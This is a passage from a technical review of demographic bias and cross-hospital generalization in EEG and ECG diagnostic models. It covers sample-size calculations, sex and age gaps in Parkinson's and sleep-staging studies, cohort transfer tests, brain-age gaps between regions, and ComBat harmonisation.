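where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies. For 80.5% and 63.7%, n is about 108. With 32 men and 19 women, the chance of detecting a gap of that size was only about 25%.

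Detecting smaller gaps, which could still harm patients, requires testing far more people. The next table applies the same formula to sensitivity, which is measured only in people who are ill. Its last column assumes that a fifth of the patients tested are ill.

| Sensitivity in the two groups | Ill people needed in each group | All people needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | about 80 | about 400 |
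| 80% and 70% | about 290 | about 1,450 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 | about 5,450 |

### What resampling can and cannot do

Kurbatskaya and colleagues calculated intervals by bootstrapping. They drew people at random from the test group 100 times, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the results each time. They reported an accuracy of 72.0% to 89.0% for men and 54.1% to 73.3% for women, and described the difference as significant. The simple formula gives wider ranges, about 67% to 94% for men and 42% to 85% for women.

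Bootstrapping estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of people, but it only resamples the original people. If the 11 women with Parkinson's happen to be unusually hard to diagnose, they are just as hard to diagnose in every repetition. Increasing the repetitions from 100 to a million would make the confidence interval more stable but add no information about other women.

Confidence intervals for a single centre can be far too narrow. San Diego had three women in the test group, and the model classified two of them correctly. The published accuracy is 66.7%, with an interval from 66.7% to 66.7%. The interval has no width because Kurbatskaya and colleagues resampled separately within each combination of centre, sex and diagnosis, so a centre's only ill woman appeared in every repetition, with the same wrong result. An exact interval for two correct answers out of three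 is about 9% to 99%.

Resampling one test group also doesn't show how the results would change if different people were used for training. *MambaPD* (2026) compares several networks that detect Parkinson's from resting EEG, with no person in both the training and test sets. Three of them were about 71% accurate on one dataset, and the results varied more with which people were tested than with which network was used.

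The study's explanation for the gap is weak for the same reason. Kurbatskaya and colleagues suggest that the disease is harder to detect in women because they have lower activity at frontal and parietal electrodes. They compared men and women on many features, but no difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They list the limited number of patients and low statistical power among the study's limitations.

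### Later studies of sex

Later work has not found a consistent advantage for one sex. In *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026), models for detecting Parkinson's from voice recordings did significantly better than chance for women but not for men in the larger datasets, even though the data contained equal numbers of women and men.

Zorzet, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring sex-related Biases in Deep Learning Models for Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, used EEG from 106 people who imagined moving their left or right hand. They trained a network on equal numbers of men and women to identify which hand each person was imagining. Its accuracy was 75% for women and 68% for men in one dataset, and 74% and 69% in the other. Neither gap was statistically significant. Zorzet and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to differences in how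 distinct a person's left-hand and right-hand signals are, which they measured from covariance matrices without using the network. In the first dataset, this measure correlated strongly with accuracy (0.83). The explanation fits the second dataset less well, because in its second session the network was 5 percentage points more accurate for women even though their signals were no more distinct than men's.

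Adding EEG may also reduce a performance gap in models that use other data. In *EEG recordings during visuo‐attentive task reduce sex bias in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, Amato, Lassi and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish people with subjective cognitive decline, who notice their memory or thinking getting worse, from healthy people. Models using clinical data alone had an AUROC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. Adding EEG responses recorded during an attention task raised these to 0.77 and 0.75. The study had only 19 healthy participants, so the margin of error on each figure is at least 0.12. The reported p-value for the original gap, below 0.00001, is far too small for a sample of that size. It probably comes from running the models repeatedly on the same people, which has the same weakness as repeated resampling.

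There is also little evidence so far on bias in foundation models for brain signals and on bias correction. According to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), almost no one has systematically evaluated bias in these models. *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data* (2025) covers bias correction, which a later section discusses.

### Sleep staging in 6,633 recordings

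Sleep research has much larger collections of recordings than resting-EEG research. In *SLEEPYLAND*, Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025) trained three types of sleep-staging network on up to 27,494 recordings from a US archive. They tested the networks on recordings from the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, which contributed no training data. For 6,633 of these recordings, they knew the person's age and sex, how many times per hour breathing stopped or became shallow (a measure of sleep apnoea), and how often the legs moved.

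Their measure of performance was the macro-F1 score. For one sleep stage,

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV),

and macro-F1 is the average over the five stages.

A plain comparison of men and women would have been misleading, because the women were on average 4.1 years younger and had 8.6 fewer breathing events an hour. Dei Rossi and colleagues therefore fitted a regression in which age, sex, breathing events and leg movements each have their own effect. If m is the expected score,

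ln(m / (1 − m)) = constant + curve for age + effect of being male + effect of breathing events + effect of leg movements.

The baseline is a 50-year-old woman with no breathing events or leg movements. The combined model's constant of 1.12 gives her a score of 0.754. The effect of being male is −0.06, which lowers the score to 0.743. The gap is about one point overall but nearly three points for deep sleep. Scores were also lower for the youngest and oldest people, and they fell as breathing events and leg movements became more frequent. With thousands of recordings, researchers can measure a one-point difference, whereas the Parkinson's study could not reliably measure a 17-point one.

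The decline in F1 with age needs cautious interpretation because F1 depends on how common a sleep stage is. For example, if a model detects deep sleep with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in everyone, its F1 score is 0.80 for a young adult who spends 20% of the night in deep sleep, but 0.58 for an older person who spends 5% of the night in it. The score falls because false alarms outnumber correct detections when deep sleep is that rare. Part of the decline may therefore reflect the shorter deep sleep of older people, and reporting sensitivity and specificity by age would show how much.

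Dei Rossi and colleagues also combined the networks into an ensemble by averaging the probabilities they gave each stage. The ensemble's median score was higher than a single network's in 94.9% of comparisons, but it did not remove the bias. The effect of being male was −0.03, −0.04 and −0.09 for the three types of network and −0.06 for the ensemble. Averaging cancels errors that differ between networks but keeps those they share, and all of the networks did worse for men.

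Training a model on many people does not make it general if they all come from one study. Dei Rossi and colleagues trained one of the networks only on the Sleep Heart Health Study, a collection of 8,444 recordings from people with an average age of 63. Its score came close to that of the fully trained version on that collection but fell sharply on the others. In a separate comparison, adding six more collections to the training data improved the ensemble on five of seven outside datasets.

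### Five sleep stagers on the same insomnia patients

Hanif, Aloulou and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Insomnia*, tested five published sleep-staging programs on 904 patients with chronic insomnia at a Paris hospital. They related each program's macro-F1 score to sex, age and body mass index separately, so the effects may overlap. The earlier scores in the table come from a public dataset of 25 healthy people.

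| Program | Macro-F1, healthy people | Macro-F1, insomnia patients | Differences among the insomnia patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSSC | 0.82 | 0.66 | Least affected by age |
| U-Sleep | 0.83 | 0.62 | Least affected by age |
| Luna | not available | 0.56 | Strongly better for younger people |
| STAGES | 0.78 | 0.54 | Strongly better for younger people, slightly better for women |
| YASA | 0.79 | 0.52 | Moderately better for younger people |

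All the programs were tested on the same patients and labels, so the differences in age bias between them must come from the programs or their training data. The shared drop in performance is harder to interpret. It could come from the fragmented sleep of people with insomnia, from the hospital's recording device, which was probably absent from the training data, or from having one technician score every recording.

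### Apnoea in children and heart failure in adults

Sleep EEG can also reveal apnoea, because a blocked airway often wakes the brain briefly. Manjunath, Cheemakurthi and Sathyanarayana (2026), in *Deep Learning Approaches for Sleep Apnea Classification from Polysomnographic EEG Signals*, trained five models to decide whether a 30-second stretch of sleep contained disturbed breathing. The training set had 2,410 children and the test set had 575 others, with the same proportions of each age and sex in both. The best model had an AUROC of 0.750.

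All five models did better for girls. The 245 girls and 330 boys in the test set were similar in age and had almost the same number of breathing events per hour (2.12 and 2.21), so neither age nor severity explains the gap. Results were best at ages 8 and 10 and clearly worse at ages 2 to 6 and 13 to 18. The peaks at single ages could easily be chance, because the 575 children were spread over the whole age range and the data were split only once. But the weaker results at both ends of the age range resemble those from Bern.

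The same study shows how a mixed population can inflate a model's AUROC. The best model scored 0.750 overall but only 0.68 to 0.73 within each sleep stage or while the child was awake. The overall AUROC also compares stretches of recording from different stages, so a model can raise its score by recognising the stages in which disturbed breathing is more common. Age can inflate a dementia model's AUROC in the same way.

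For race, the largest study here uses the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Patel, An and Chen (2026), in *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, predicted heart failure in 187,694 patients with high blood pressure or a previous heart attack. They measured performance with the C-index, which is similar to AUROC but for events over time. It is the probability that, of two patients, the one who develops heart failure sooner has the higher predicted risk.

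| | Conventional network | Foundation model | Same design as the foundation model, not pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-index overall | 0.800 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| Largest gap between racial groups | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.055 |

Each model's scores for men and women differed by less than 0.009. All three models did best for Black patients, 16.4% of whom developed heart failure, compared with 10.4% of White and 7.0% of Asian patients. Patel and colleagues suggest this is because the models had more events to learn from.

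The foundation model had the smallest racial gap, but the conventional network performed better for all three racial groups. A gap can shrink because the best-served group does worse, so it should be reported alongside the results for each group.

Another ECG model, in *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026), also performed almost equally for men and women, with an AUROC 0.8 points higher for men. Its specificity was above 90% for people aged 10 to 90, but 78% for children under 10 and 85% for people over 90.

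### Where a gap comes from

A model can perform worse for a group because the group's signals are noisier, the disease appears differently in that group, its labels are less reliable, or the model's decision cut-off suits another group better. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to find the cause before changing the model.

The cut-off is the easiest to check. If a group has the same AUROC as others but lower sensitivity and higher specificity, the model ranks its patients equally well and only the cut-off is wrong for them. For this check, the AUROC must be calculated from the model's scores, not just its yes or no answers. Kurbatskaya and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.81 for men and 0.67 for women, but in every row of their results the AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, as it does when calculated from yes or no answers alone. It is therefore impossible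 to tell from their figures whether the cut-off or the ranking is poor.

The published sensitivities and specificities still allow a rough estimate of the true AUROCs. If the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROCs are about 0.90 for men and 0.78 for women. The best balanced cut-off for women would then raise their sensitivity from 46% to about 70% and lower their specificity from 88% to about 70%. For men, the best balanced cut-off would give about 82% for both. On these assumptions, the cut-off explains many of the missed diagnoses in women but not the whole gap between women and men. A later section covers whether to set a separate cut-off for each group.

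Differences in the disease are harder to rule out. The men with Parkinson's whom the model missed were at early or middle stages, but some of the women it missed had had the disease for over eight years, so mild disease alone does not explain the result. In the apnoea study, the models seem to detect the brain's awakening more than the blocked airway. In deep sleep, when people wake less easily, the best model found only 48% of the stretches with disturbed breathing, compared with 87% when the child was awake. If apnoea wakes one group less often than another, such a model will miss more of that group's events even if their breathing is equally disturbed.

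Differences in recording conditions can also produce a performance gap between groups. In the Parkinson's study, the Iowa City participants had their eyes open and the others had them closed. Four of the Iowa City participants, two of them women, had Parkinson's, and the model detected only about one of the four. Signal quality can also differ between groups, for instance when hair holds the electrodes away from the scalp.

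Labels are the cause of performance gaps that researchers most easily overlook, because every measure of error treats them as correct. Dei Rossi and colleagues used two datasets in which five experts scored the same nights of sleep, and compared each expert with the consensus. The experts' average macro-F1 was 78.6% for healthy people and 72.7% for people with sleep apnoea, and the ensemble dropped by a similar amount, from 85.2% to 80.2%. At least part of the ensemble's lower score for apnoea patients therefore reflects sleep that is hard for anyone to score. Labels can also differ systematically between groups if doctors recognise a disease later in one group and record early cases as healthy. A model that correctly flags those patients will then appear to raise false alarms. Researchers can check the labels directly by asking a second expert to review a sample from each group without seeing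 the model's output.

Comparing several models on the same patients helps narrow down the cause. If all the models do worse for a group, the problem probably lies in the signals, the disease, the labels or shared training data. The networks in Bern had similar biases, which fits this pattern. If only some models do worse, as with age in the Paris study, a better model may already exist.

### Small and overlapping groups

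A model that works for women and for older people may still fail older women, and may do even worse for older women from an ethnic minority. But the groups get smaller with every added characteristic. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, one common method gives a minimum sample of 511 patients, which includes about 370 White, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients.

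Sensitivity depends on even fewer people. KAISEN notes that only ill people count and that the smaller group limits the comparison. Suppose a test includes 1,000 people, of whom 8% are Black. If half of these are women and a quarter of those women are over 75, the test includes 10 Black women over 75. If a fifth of them are ill, the estimate of sensitivity for this group depends on two patients. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 ill people, as calculated in an earlier section, so the test would need about 31,000 participants.

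Searching many small groups for the worst result can also make a model's performance look unequal when it isn't. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 80% for everyone, and researchers divide the patients into 24 groups by age, sex and ethnicity, with 10 ill people in each. There is a 95% chance that at least one group will have a measured sensitivity of 60% or lower, and a 93% chance that at least one will have 100%. The largest gap between any two groups, which Patel and colleagues use as their measure, therefore tends to grow with the number of groups even when the model works equally well for all of them.

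Researchers can limit this by naming the groups they will compare before they see the results, and by reporting the number of ill people and an uncertainty interval with every figure. A regression like the one Dei Rossi and colleagues used makes better use of limited data than analysing each group separately, because patients of every age help to estimate the effect of sex. But it assumes that sex has the same effect at every age unless researchers add a term for the combination of age and sex, and estimating that term also requires many older women and many older men. Where a group is too small for any useful estimate, researchers can say only that the model's performance in that group is unknown.

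## Testing a model on other hospitals and countries

Most EEG studies draw their test participants from the same hospitals as their training participants. Such a study can compare a model's performance between men and women or between younger and older people, but it gives little information about how the model would perform at other hospitals. To measure that, researchers need a test cohort from hospitals that contributed no training data.

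### Three ways to test across cohorts

In ordinary cross-validation, researchers pool all their cohorts and split the pool by person, so every cohort appears in both training and testing. A model can then score well by recognising the cohort. *Benchmarking External Generalization of SPD Matrix Learning for Resting-State fMRI Connectome Prediction* (2026) raises this problem for predicting age from brain scans in six datasets. People in one dataset average 17 years old and those in the others are mostly adults, so a model that identifies the dataset can roughly predict a person's age from that alone.

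Leave-one-cohort-out testing trains a model on all cohorts but one and tests it on the one left out, repeating this for each cohort. It comes closest to measuring how well a model built from all the available data will work on a hospital's own patients. Dei Rossi and colleagues' sleep-staging test in Bern was a single round of this kind. Five cohorts give only five results, which are not independent because any two training sets share three cohorts.

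Leave-one-cohort-in testing trains a model on a single cohort and tests it on each of the others. Five cohorts give 20 train-test pairs, which can show that a model transfers from cohort A to cohort B but not from B to A. However, a model trained on a small cohort will do badly because it has too few people to learn from, even if those patients are typical.

The full table of directions covers every possible training set. With D cohorts, the number of tests is

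Σ over n from 1 to D − 1 of (D choose n) × (D − n) = D × (2^(D−1) − 1),

which is 75 for five cohorts and 5,110 for ten. It shows how accuracy changes as researchers add cohorts. Each added cohort also adds people, so a gain can come from greater variety or simply from more data, unless researchers keep the total number of people fixed.

### New people on the same equipment

The 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested models only on people who were not in the training data, but whose data was collected in the same way. *EEG Foundation Challenge* (Aristimunha, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 128-channel recordings of more than 3,000 people aged 5 to 21. Teams trained models on public releases of the data and submitted code, which the organisers ran on an unpublished release.

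One task was to predict from two seconds of EEG how quickly someone responded to a change on a screen. The other was to predict a mental-health score based on a questionnaire that parents filled in. The organisers divided each model's root mean squared error by the standard deviation of the true values, so a model that always predicts the average scores 1. One minus the square of this score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

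According to the NeurIPS EEG competition's *Leaderboard*, 1,183 teams or individuals took part. The winning scores, where lower is better, were 0.887 for response time and 0.978 for mental health, which means the models explained about 21% and 4% of the variation. Only three teams scored below 0.99 on the mental-health task. Even these results may overstate performance, because the organisers forgot to shuffle the samples and some teams exploited the fact that neighbouring samples probably came from the same person. Resting and task EEG may contain little information about a questionnaire score, so the weak mental-health results do not show that the models failed to transfer.

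### Predicting age in unseen datasets

Age is a more useful target for comparing cohorts because it means the same thing everywhere and the EEG clearly contains information about it. In *Assessing the robustness of deep learning based brain age prediction models*, Tveitstøl and colleagues (2025) tested 1,805 combinations of network and preprocessing settings on five datasets, training either on all but one dataset or on only one. The table gives their leave-one-dataset-out results. The last column is √(1 − R²), which would be 1 for a model that always guessed the dataset's average age.

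| Dataset left out | Correlation r | R² | Typical error, in standard deviations of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | −0.01 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.23 | −4.66 | 2.4 |
| E | 0.10 | −70.98 | 8.5 |

When the models had only one training dataset, r ranged from −0.11 to 0.84 and R² from −704.89 to 0.65.

A model can rank people's ages fairly well and still have a negative R², as dataset A shows. R² separates into three parts:

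R² = r² − (r − s_p / s_a)² − ((m_p − m_a) / s_a)²,

where m_p and s_p are the average and standard deviation of the predicted ages and m_a and s_a are those of the real ages. The second part is the penalty for predictions that are too spread out or too bunched together, and the third is the penalty for being too high or too low on average. For dataset A, r² is 0.40, so the ranking alone would have supported an R² of 0.40 and the two penalties cancelled all of it. Tveitstøl and colleagues found that shifting the predictions to match the target dataset's average age, which removes the third part, greatly improved some of the R² values. A hospital can do this easily, since it knows its patients' ages.

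The values for datasets D and E are hard to interpret without the spread of ages. If the ages in a dataset have a standard deviation of 2 years, an error of 8.5 standard deviations is 17 years. A narrow age range also lowers the correlation. If a model's predictions equaled the true age plus random error with a standard deviation of 9 years, the correlation would be 0.89 in a cohort whose ages have a standard deviation of 18 years and 0.22 in one with a standard deviation of 2 years, even though the model's errors are the same size in both. Tveitstøl and colleagues report strong correlations for datasets with a broad age span.

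Hajhassani, Graignic and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Artifact Removal in EEG Age Prediction*, trained networks to predict age using healthy people from the Temple University Hospital corpus, then tested them without adjustment on three other collections. The best average errors were 7.7, 8.4 and 9.9 years. These are slightly optimistic, because each is the best of 30 combinations of network and cleaning method, chosen on the test data itself. The collection with the 9.9-year error also had the highest R², 0.63, which is possible because its ages vary more. An earlier study of resting EEG, cited in *Predicting age from resting-state scalp EEG signals with deep convolutional neural networks*, had a smaller error, 6.87 years, but a lower R², 0.37.

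Removing artefacts from the recordings did not reliably help the models transfer. Without artefact removal, the error averaged 10.0 years across the three collections and three networks. A method called GEDAI cut this to 9.3 years, and a more selective version of it to 9.4, but the other seven methods barely changed the error or increased it.

Large pre-trained models do not remove the problem either. In *NeuroAtlas*, Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026) kept such models fixed and trained only a simple final layer to detect seizures in seven datasets. When they trained that layer without labels from the target dataset, every model lost between a quarter and nearly half of its performance. All of them then did worse than a network with random weights whose final layer had learned from those labels.

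### Parkinson's disease in 75 directions

*Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers* tests the diagnosis of Parkinson's disease in every direction of transfer between five US cohorts, which contain 174 people with the disease and 111 without. A neural network classified each electrode's recording separately, and the average over electrodes and time windows determined each person's result.

The table shows accuracy using all electrodes on each cohort, by the number of other cohorts in the training set. For comparison, it includes the accuracy of giving everyone in a cohort that cohort's more common diagnosis.

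| Test cohort | People (with Parkinson's) | Same answer for everyone | 1 training cohort | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 56 (27) | 51.8% | 56.7% | 65.8% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| Iowa | 122 (81) | 66.4% | 70.3% | 73.4% | 71.1% | 77.0% |
| San Diego | 31 (15) | 51.6% | 62.1% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 64.5% |
| Oregon | 59 (38) | 64.4% | 67.4% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 72.9% |
| South Dakota | 17 (13) | 76.5% | 82.4% | 90.2% | 89.7% | 82.4% |

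Averaged over the five cohorts, accuracy rises from 67.8% with one training cohort to 71.8% with two and 72.8% with three, then falls to 70.8% with four. The gain is modest, and part of it may come from having more people in the training data. Models trained on all four other cohorts were right for 203 of the 285 people, compared with 177 for giving everyone in a cohort the same answer. In the New Mexico cohort, where 48% of people were ill, models trained on three cohorts raised fewer false alarms than models trained on one, but missed more patients. The models trained on one cohort flagged most people, finding 92% of the patients, but only 54% of the people they flagged were ill. With three training cohorts, they found 75% of the patients, and 70% of the people they flagged were ill.

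The study's headline result is an accuracy of up to 94.1% on a held-out cohort, the highest of 80 accuracies in its main results. The cohort, South Dakota, had 17 people, so 94.1% means 16 correct, and always answering "Parkinson's" would have been right for 13 (76.5%). The figure comes from models that used only the eight most informative electrodes, averaged over the four possible sets of three training cohorts. The published average and standard deviation fit only one combination of results, which is 15, 16, 16 and 17 correct. For a single model with 16 of 17 correct, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to nearly 100%, which includes the 76.5% from always answering "Parkinson's".

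Training on all four other cohorts is the closest match to real use. Trained this way, the eight-electrode model classified 14 of the 17 people correctly, while the versions with two or four electrodes classified 12 correctly. Calling everyone a patient would have been right for 13. Accuracy alone slightly understates the eight-electrode model's advantage, because it correctly identified all four healthy people as well as 10 of the 13 patients, while calling everyone a patient would misclassify all four healthy people. But four healthy people are too few to estimate specificity.

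The study also reports that transfer is strongly asymmetric. Accuracy was 87.7% from New Mexico to South Dakota and 60.6% in the other direction, a difference of 27 points. Most of that difference reflects how common the disease is in the test cohort, since always giving the same answer would score 76.5% in South Dakota and 51.8% in New Mexico, a difference of 25 points. The reported figures also match averages over every training set that includes the named cohort, alone or with others, so they do not measure training on that cohort alone and they hide differences between training cohorts. For any given test cohort, changing the named training cohort altered accuracy by less than six points. The data therefore clearly show that some cohorts are easier to score well on, but provide little evidence about which cohorts are better to train on.

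### Dividing a fall in accuracy by cause

The Parkinson's study offers a theoretical limit on the error in a new population:

R_t(f) ≤ R_S(f) + disc(P_S, P_t) + λ.

Here R_S(f) is the model's error on the training mixture, disc measures how far the two populations' distributions differ (roughly, how much the signals change), and λ is the error that remains when the link between signal and diagnosis differs between the populations. The formula gives only an upper limit and, according to the study, cannot predict the size of any particular gap.

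With diagnoses from both hospitals, researchers can directly estimate each part of the change in accuracy by changing the source population into the target population one step at a time. Suppose a model flags dementia whenever the alpha rhythm is slow. At the source hospital, 40% of patients have dementia, and the model flags 90% of them and 30% of the healthy patients. At the target hospital, 20% of patients have dementia, 55% have a slow alpha rhythm, and the model is right for 57%.

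| Population | Accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Source hospital | 78% | |
| Source patients, reweighted so that 20% are ill | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, reweighted again so that 55% have a slow rhythm | 67% | 7 points |
| Target hospital | 57% | 10 points |

The first step is to reweight the source patients, which requires only the share of ill people at the target hospital. If 20% of patients are ill there and 40% are ill in the source data, each ill source patient gets a weight of 0.20/0.40 and each healthy one a weight of 0.80/0.60. This leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

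The second step needs recordings from the target hospital but no diagnoses. After the first step, 42% of the weighted source patients have a slow rhythm, so those patients get a further weight of 0.55/0.42 and the rest get 0.45/0.58. When there are many features, a domain classifier can supply these weights. It is trained on the weighted source recordings and the target recordings, with the same total weight for each group. If it gives recording x a probability c(x) of coming from the target, the further weight for x is c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

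The last 10 points remain once the disease proportions and signals match. They come from concept shift, a change in how the signal relates to the diagnosis. A patient with a slow rhythm has a 29% chance of dementia at the target hospital, but a 43% chance among the reweighted source patients.

How the 21-point fall is split between causes depends on the order of the steps. Slow rhythms are almost equally common at the source hospital (54% of patients) and the target (55%), so starting with the signals would show little change and attribute almost the whole fall to the other causes. Starting with the disease proportions makes more sense here because dementia slows the rhythm. The target has a smaller proportion of ill patients, so slow rhythms should have been rarer there, but they were about as common as at the source.

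Reweighting cannot make up for types of patient that the source hospital never saw, and its results can be unstable when a few rare patients get very large weights. In a cohort of 17 people, each person accounts for about 6 points of accuracy, so a split into parts of 4, 7 and 10 points would be meaningless.

### When the country, the amplifier and the diagnosis all change

The remaining 10 points have no single explanation. The target hospital might have older patients, an amplifier that distorts low frequencies, or doctors who diagnose dementia later. A study with only one hospital in each country can measure only the combined effect of these differences, a problem the multinational EEG norms also have.

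In the leave-one-cohort-out test, accuracy on the American Parkinson's cohorts ranged from 57.1% in New Mexico to 82.4% in South Dakota, so a 25-point fall between two countries would be no larger than the range between hospitals in one country. San Diego and Oregon each used an amplifier from a different maker than New Mexico and Iowa did. The New Mexico recordings combined eyes open and eyes closed, while the others had eyes open. Average scores for motor symptoms were 13.4 in Iowa and 32.5 in Oregon, where a higher score means worse symptoms. A simple classifier could identify a recording's cohort from the network's internal representation with over 90% accuracy in most tests.

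Patients with the same diagnosis can also differ between countries. *Source-space EEG alpha activity reveals brain age gaps due to neurodegeneration and disparity* (Otero, Carriel-Rubilar and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 10 countries. Its patients with mild cognitive impairment averaged 27.0 out of 30 on a standard memory and thinking test in Colombia and 25.0 in Turkey. Healthy Colombians averaged 27.9, less than a point above the patients there. The patients' average age was 62.5 in Colombia and 73.2 in Turkey. A model that separates ill from healthy people in Turkey has a harder task in Colombia, regardless of any differences between the two populations' brains.

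To attribute a drop in a model's performance to demography, researchers need data from several hospitals in each country, so that they can compare the difference between countries with the usual difference between hospitals. As earlier sections explain, they also need overlapping age ranges, shared equipment and a second review of some diagnoses.

### Older-looking brains in Latin America

The same difficulty affects comparisons of brain-age gaps between world regions. A brain-age gap is the age a model predicts for a person minus their real age, and researchers often interpret a positive gap as faster ageing. In *Brain clocks capture diversity and disparity in aging and dementia*, Moguilner, Baez and colleagues (2024) trained models on EEG from healthy people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Cuba, and in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

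| Trained on | Tested on | Average gap | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and Turkey | Europe and Turkey | +1.07 years | 6.54 years |
| Europe and Turkey | Latin America | +5.24 years | 7.23 years |
| Latin America | Europe and Turkey | −2.34 years | 5.69 years |
| Latin America | Latin America | +5.34 years | 9.82 years |

Moguilner and colleagues link the larger gaps to living conditions, and the case for this is reasonable. Functional MRI, which uses different machines, showed the same pattern, with a gap of +5.60 years for Latin Americans when the model had been trained elsewhere. The gap also grew from healthy people to those with mild impairment and then to those with Alzheimer's disease, so it tracks something medically relevant. Countries with more income inequality had larger gaps. The researchers also found that differences in signal quality did not explain the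 results.

Otero and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model based only on alpha activity. Among 681 healthy people, the gap was larger in countries with high inequality than in those with low inequality. They standardised the signals within each centre and found no link between a country's inequality and the number of electrodes used or the signal quality.

The first evidence of model error is in the last row of the table. A model trained on healthy Latin Americans and tested on others from the same population should be about right on average, because its training data already reflects any regional difference in ageing. The average gap of +5.34 years therefore suggests a poor fit or an uneven split between training and test people. The opposite signs in the middle two rows are inconclusive, because either faster ageing in Latin America or equipment that makes every Latin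 American recording look older would produce them.

Inequality is also measured by country, so Otero and colleagues had ten values of it, not 681. Their high-inequality group contained only Colombia and Brazil, and 252 of the 351 people in the middle group were Turkish. Anything unusual about the recordings in one of these countries would look like an effect of inequality. The effect was also small, with inequality explaining about 3% of the variation in healthy people's gaps.

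Age differences can create false gaps too. Brain-age models pull their predictions towards the average age of the training data, so they overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, a study of MRI models, found that apparent differences between datasets largely disappeared after accounting for age. *Association of bilingual language use with brain age* also warns that uncorrected gaps can exaggerate differences between groups whose ages don't match. Otero and colleagues used a straight line to correct for this bias, but their healthy Colombians averaged 59.5 years of age and their healthy Chileans 70.1, so the comparison depends on that line being right at both ages. Shifting predictions to match each country's average age would not help, because it would set every country's average gap to zero and erase any real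 difference.

The most direct way to find the cause of the gap is to record people of matched ages from both regions on the same amplifier model with the same protocol, and to train the model on data from both. The gap should disappear if it comes from equipment. If it comes from living conditions, it should remain, and it should be larger for people with less schooling or income than for their neighbours recorded in the same hospital.

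Repeating the recordings some years later would show whether people in one region are ageing faster. Faster ageing would widen the gap between predicted and actual age, whereas an error caused by equipment would stay the same as long as the equipment did. In MRI, *Rate of brain aging associates with future executive function* reports that changes in this gap over time were linked to later planning and control skills in older Singaporeans and in children, although the researchers had to retrain the model for the children.

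A five-year gap at age 65 that had built up steadily since age 20 would grow by about 0.11 years a year, or 0.56 years over a five-year follow-up. Detecting that growth with 80% power would take about 1,270 people in each region, if individual changes in predicted age over those five years had a standard deviation of 5 years. A constant gap could come from an equipment fault, but it could also come from poor conditions in childhood that left a lasting difference in the EEG without making adults age faster.

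## Aligning recordings from different sites and populations

When a model does worse at a new hospital, researchers often adjust the recordings before changing the model. They estimate how the new site's signals differ from those in the training data and remove the difference. This can work well when the difference comes from amplifiers, electrodes or head shape, but it can do harm when the sites also differ in their patients' age or health, because the adjustment may remove information the model needs.

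### ComBat

ComBat adjusts measures such as the alpha power in each brain region. Its developers designed it for gene-activity data, where batches from different laboratory runs differ systematically. In the notation of Nugent and colleagues, the value of measure v for person j at site i is

y_ijv = α_v + X_ij β_v + γ_iv + δ_iv ε_ijv.

Here α_v is the overall average, X_ij lists the person's known characteristics, such as age and sex, and β_v holds the effects of those characteristics. The site adds γ_iv to everyone's value and multiplies the individual variation ε_ijv by δ_iv. The method has four steps:

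1. Fit a regression with the known characteristics and the sites. *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging* explains that the site effects, weighted by the number of people at each site, have to add up to zero. Otherwise one could raise every γ by 1, lower α by 1, and fit the data equally well.
2. Subtract the average and the effects of the characteristics, and divide each measure by its standard deviation, so that all measures are on one scale.
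3. Estimate γ and δ for every site and measure, and shrink these estimates towards a common value.
4. Remove the shrunken site effects, γ* and δ*, and add the average and the effects of the characteristics back:

y′ = (y − α̂ − X β̂ − γ*) / δ* + α̂ + X β̂.

The shrinkage matters most for small sites, whose estimates are noisy. ComBat pulls a site's estimated shift for one measure, γ̂, towards the site's average shift over all measures, γ̄. In standardised units,

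γ* = (n τ² γ̂ + δ² γ̄) / (n τ² + δ²),

where n is the number of people at the site and τ² is the variance of the site's shifts from one measure to another. With δ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1, the result for a site with 10 people lies halfway between γ̂ and γ̄. For a site with 100 people, γ̂ gets 91% of the weight. Shrinkage only makes sense if a site's measures tend to shift together. Nugent and colleagues harmonised each frequency band separately because they expected noise to affect different parts of the spectrum differently.

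They also tested whether harmonisation preserved the effect of age in their MEG recordings. Before harmonisation, a cubic curve in age explained 51% of the variation in delta power (1 to 3 Hz in their study). After ComBat it explained only 11%. After GAM-ComBat, which replaces ComBat's regression with a smooth curve estimated from the data, it explained 53%. Among people aged 20 to 30, GAM-ComBat also raised the median agreement between the studies' maps of beta power from 0.59 to 0.82, but barely changed the already high agreement for alpha.

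Nugent and colleagues conclude that ordinary ComBat fails to keep curved age effects, but that cannot be the whole explanation. They gave it age squared and age cubed as well as age, so it could have fitted the same kind of curve. In the delta, theta and beta bands, ComBat even increased the variation linked to study, which it should have reduced. The software may have handled the three related age columns badly. Plotting a measure against age before and after harmonisation would reveal the problem.

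### Pooling eight studies of chronic pain

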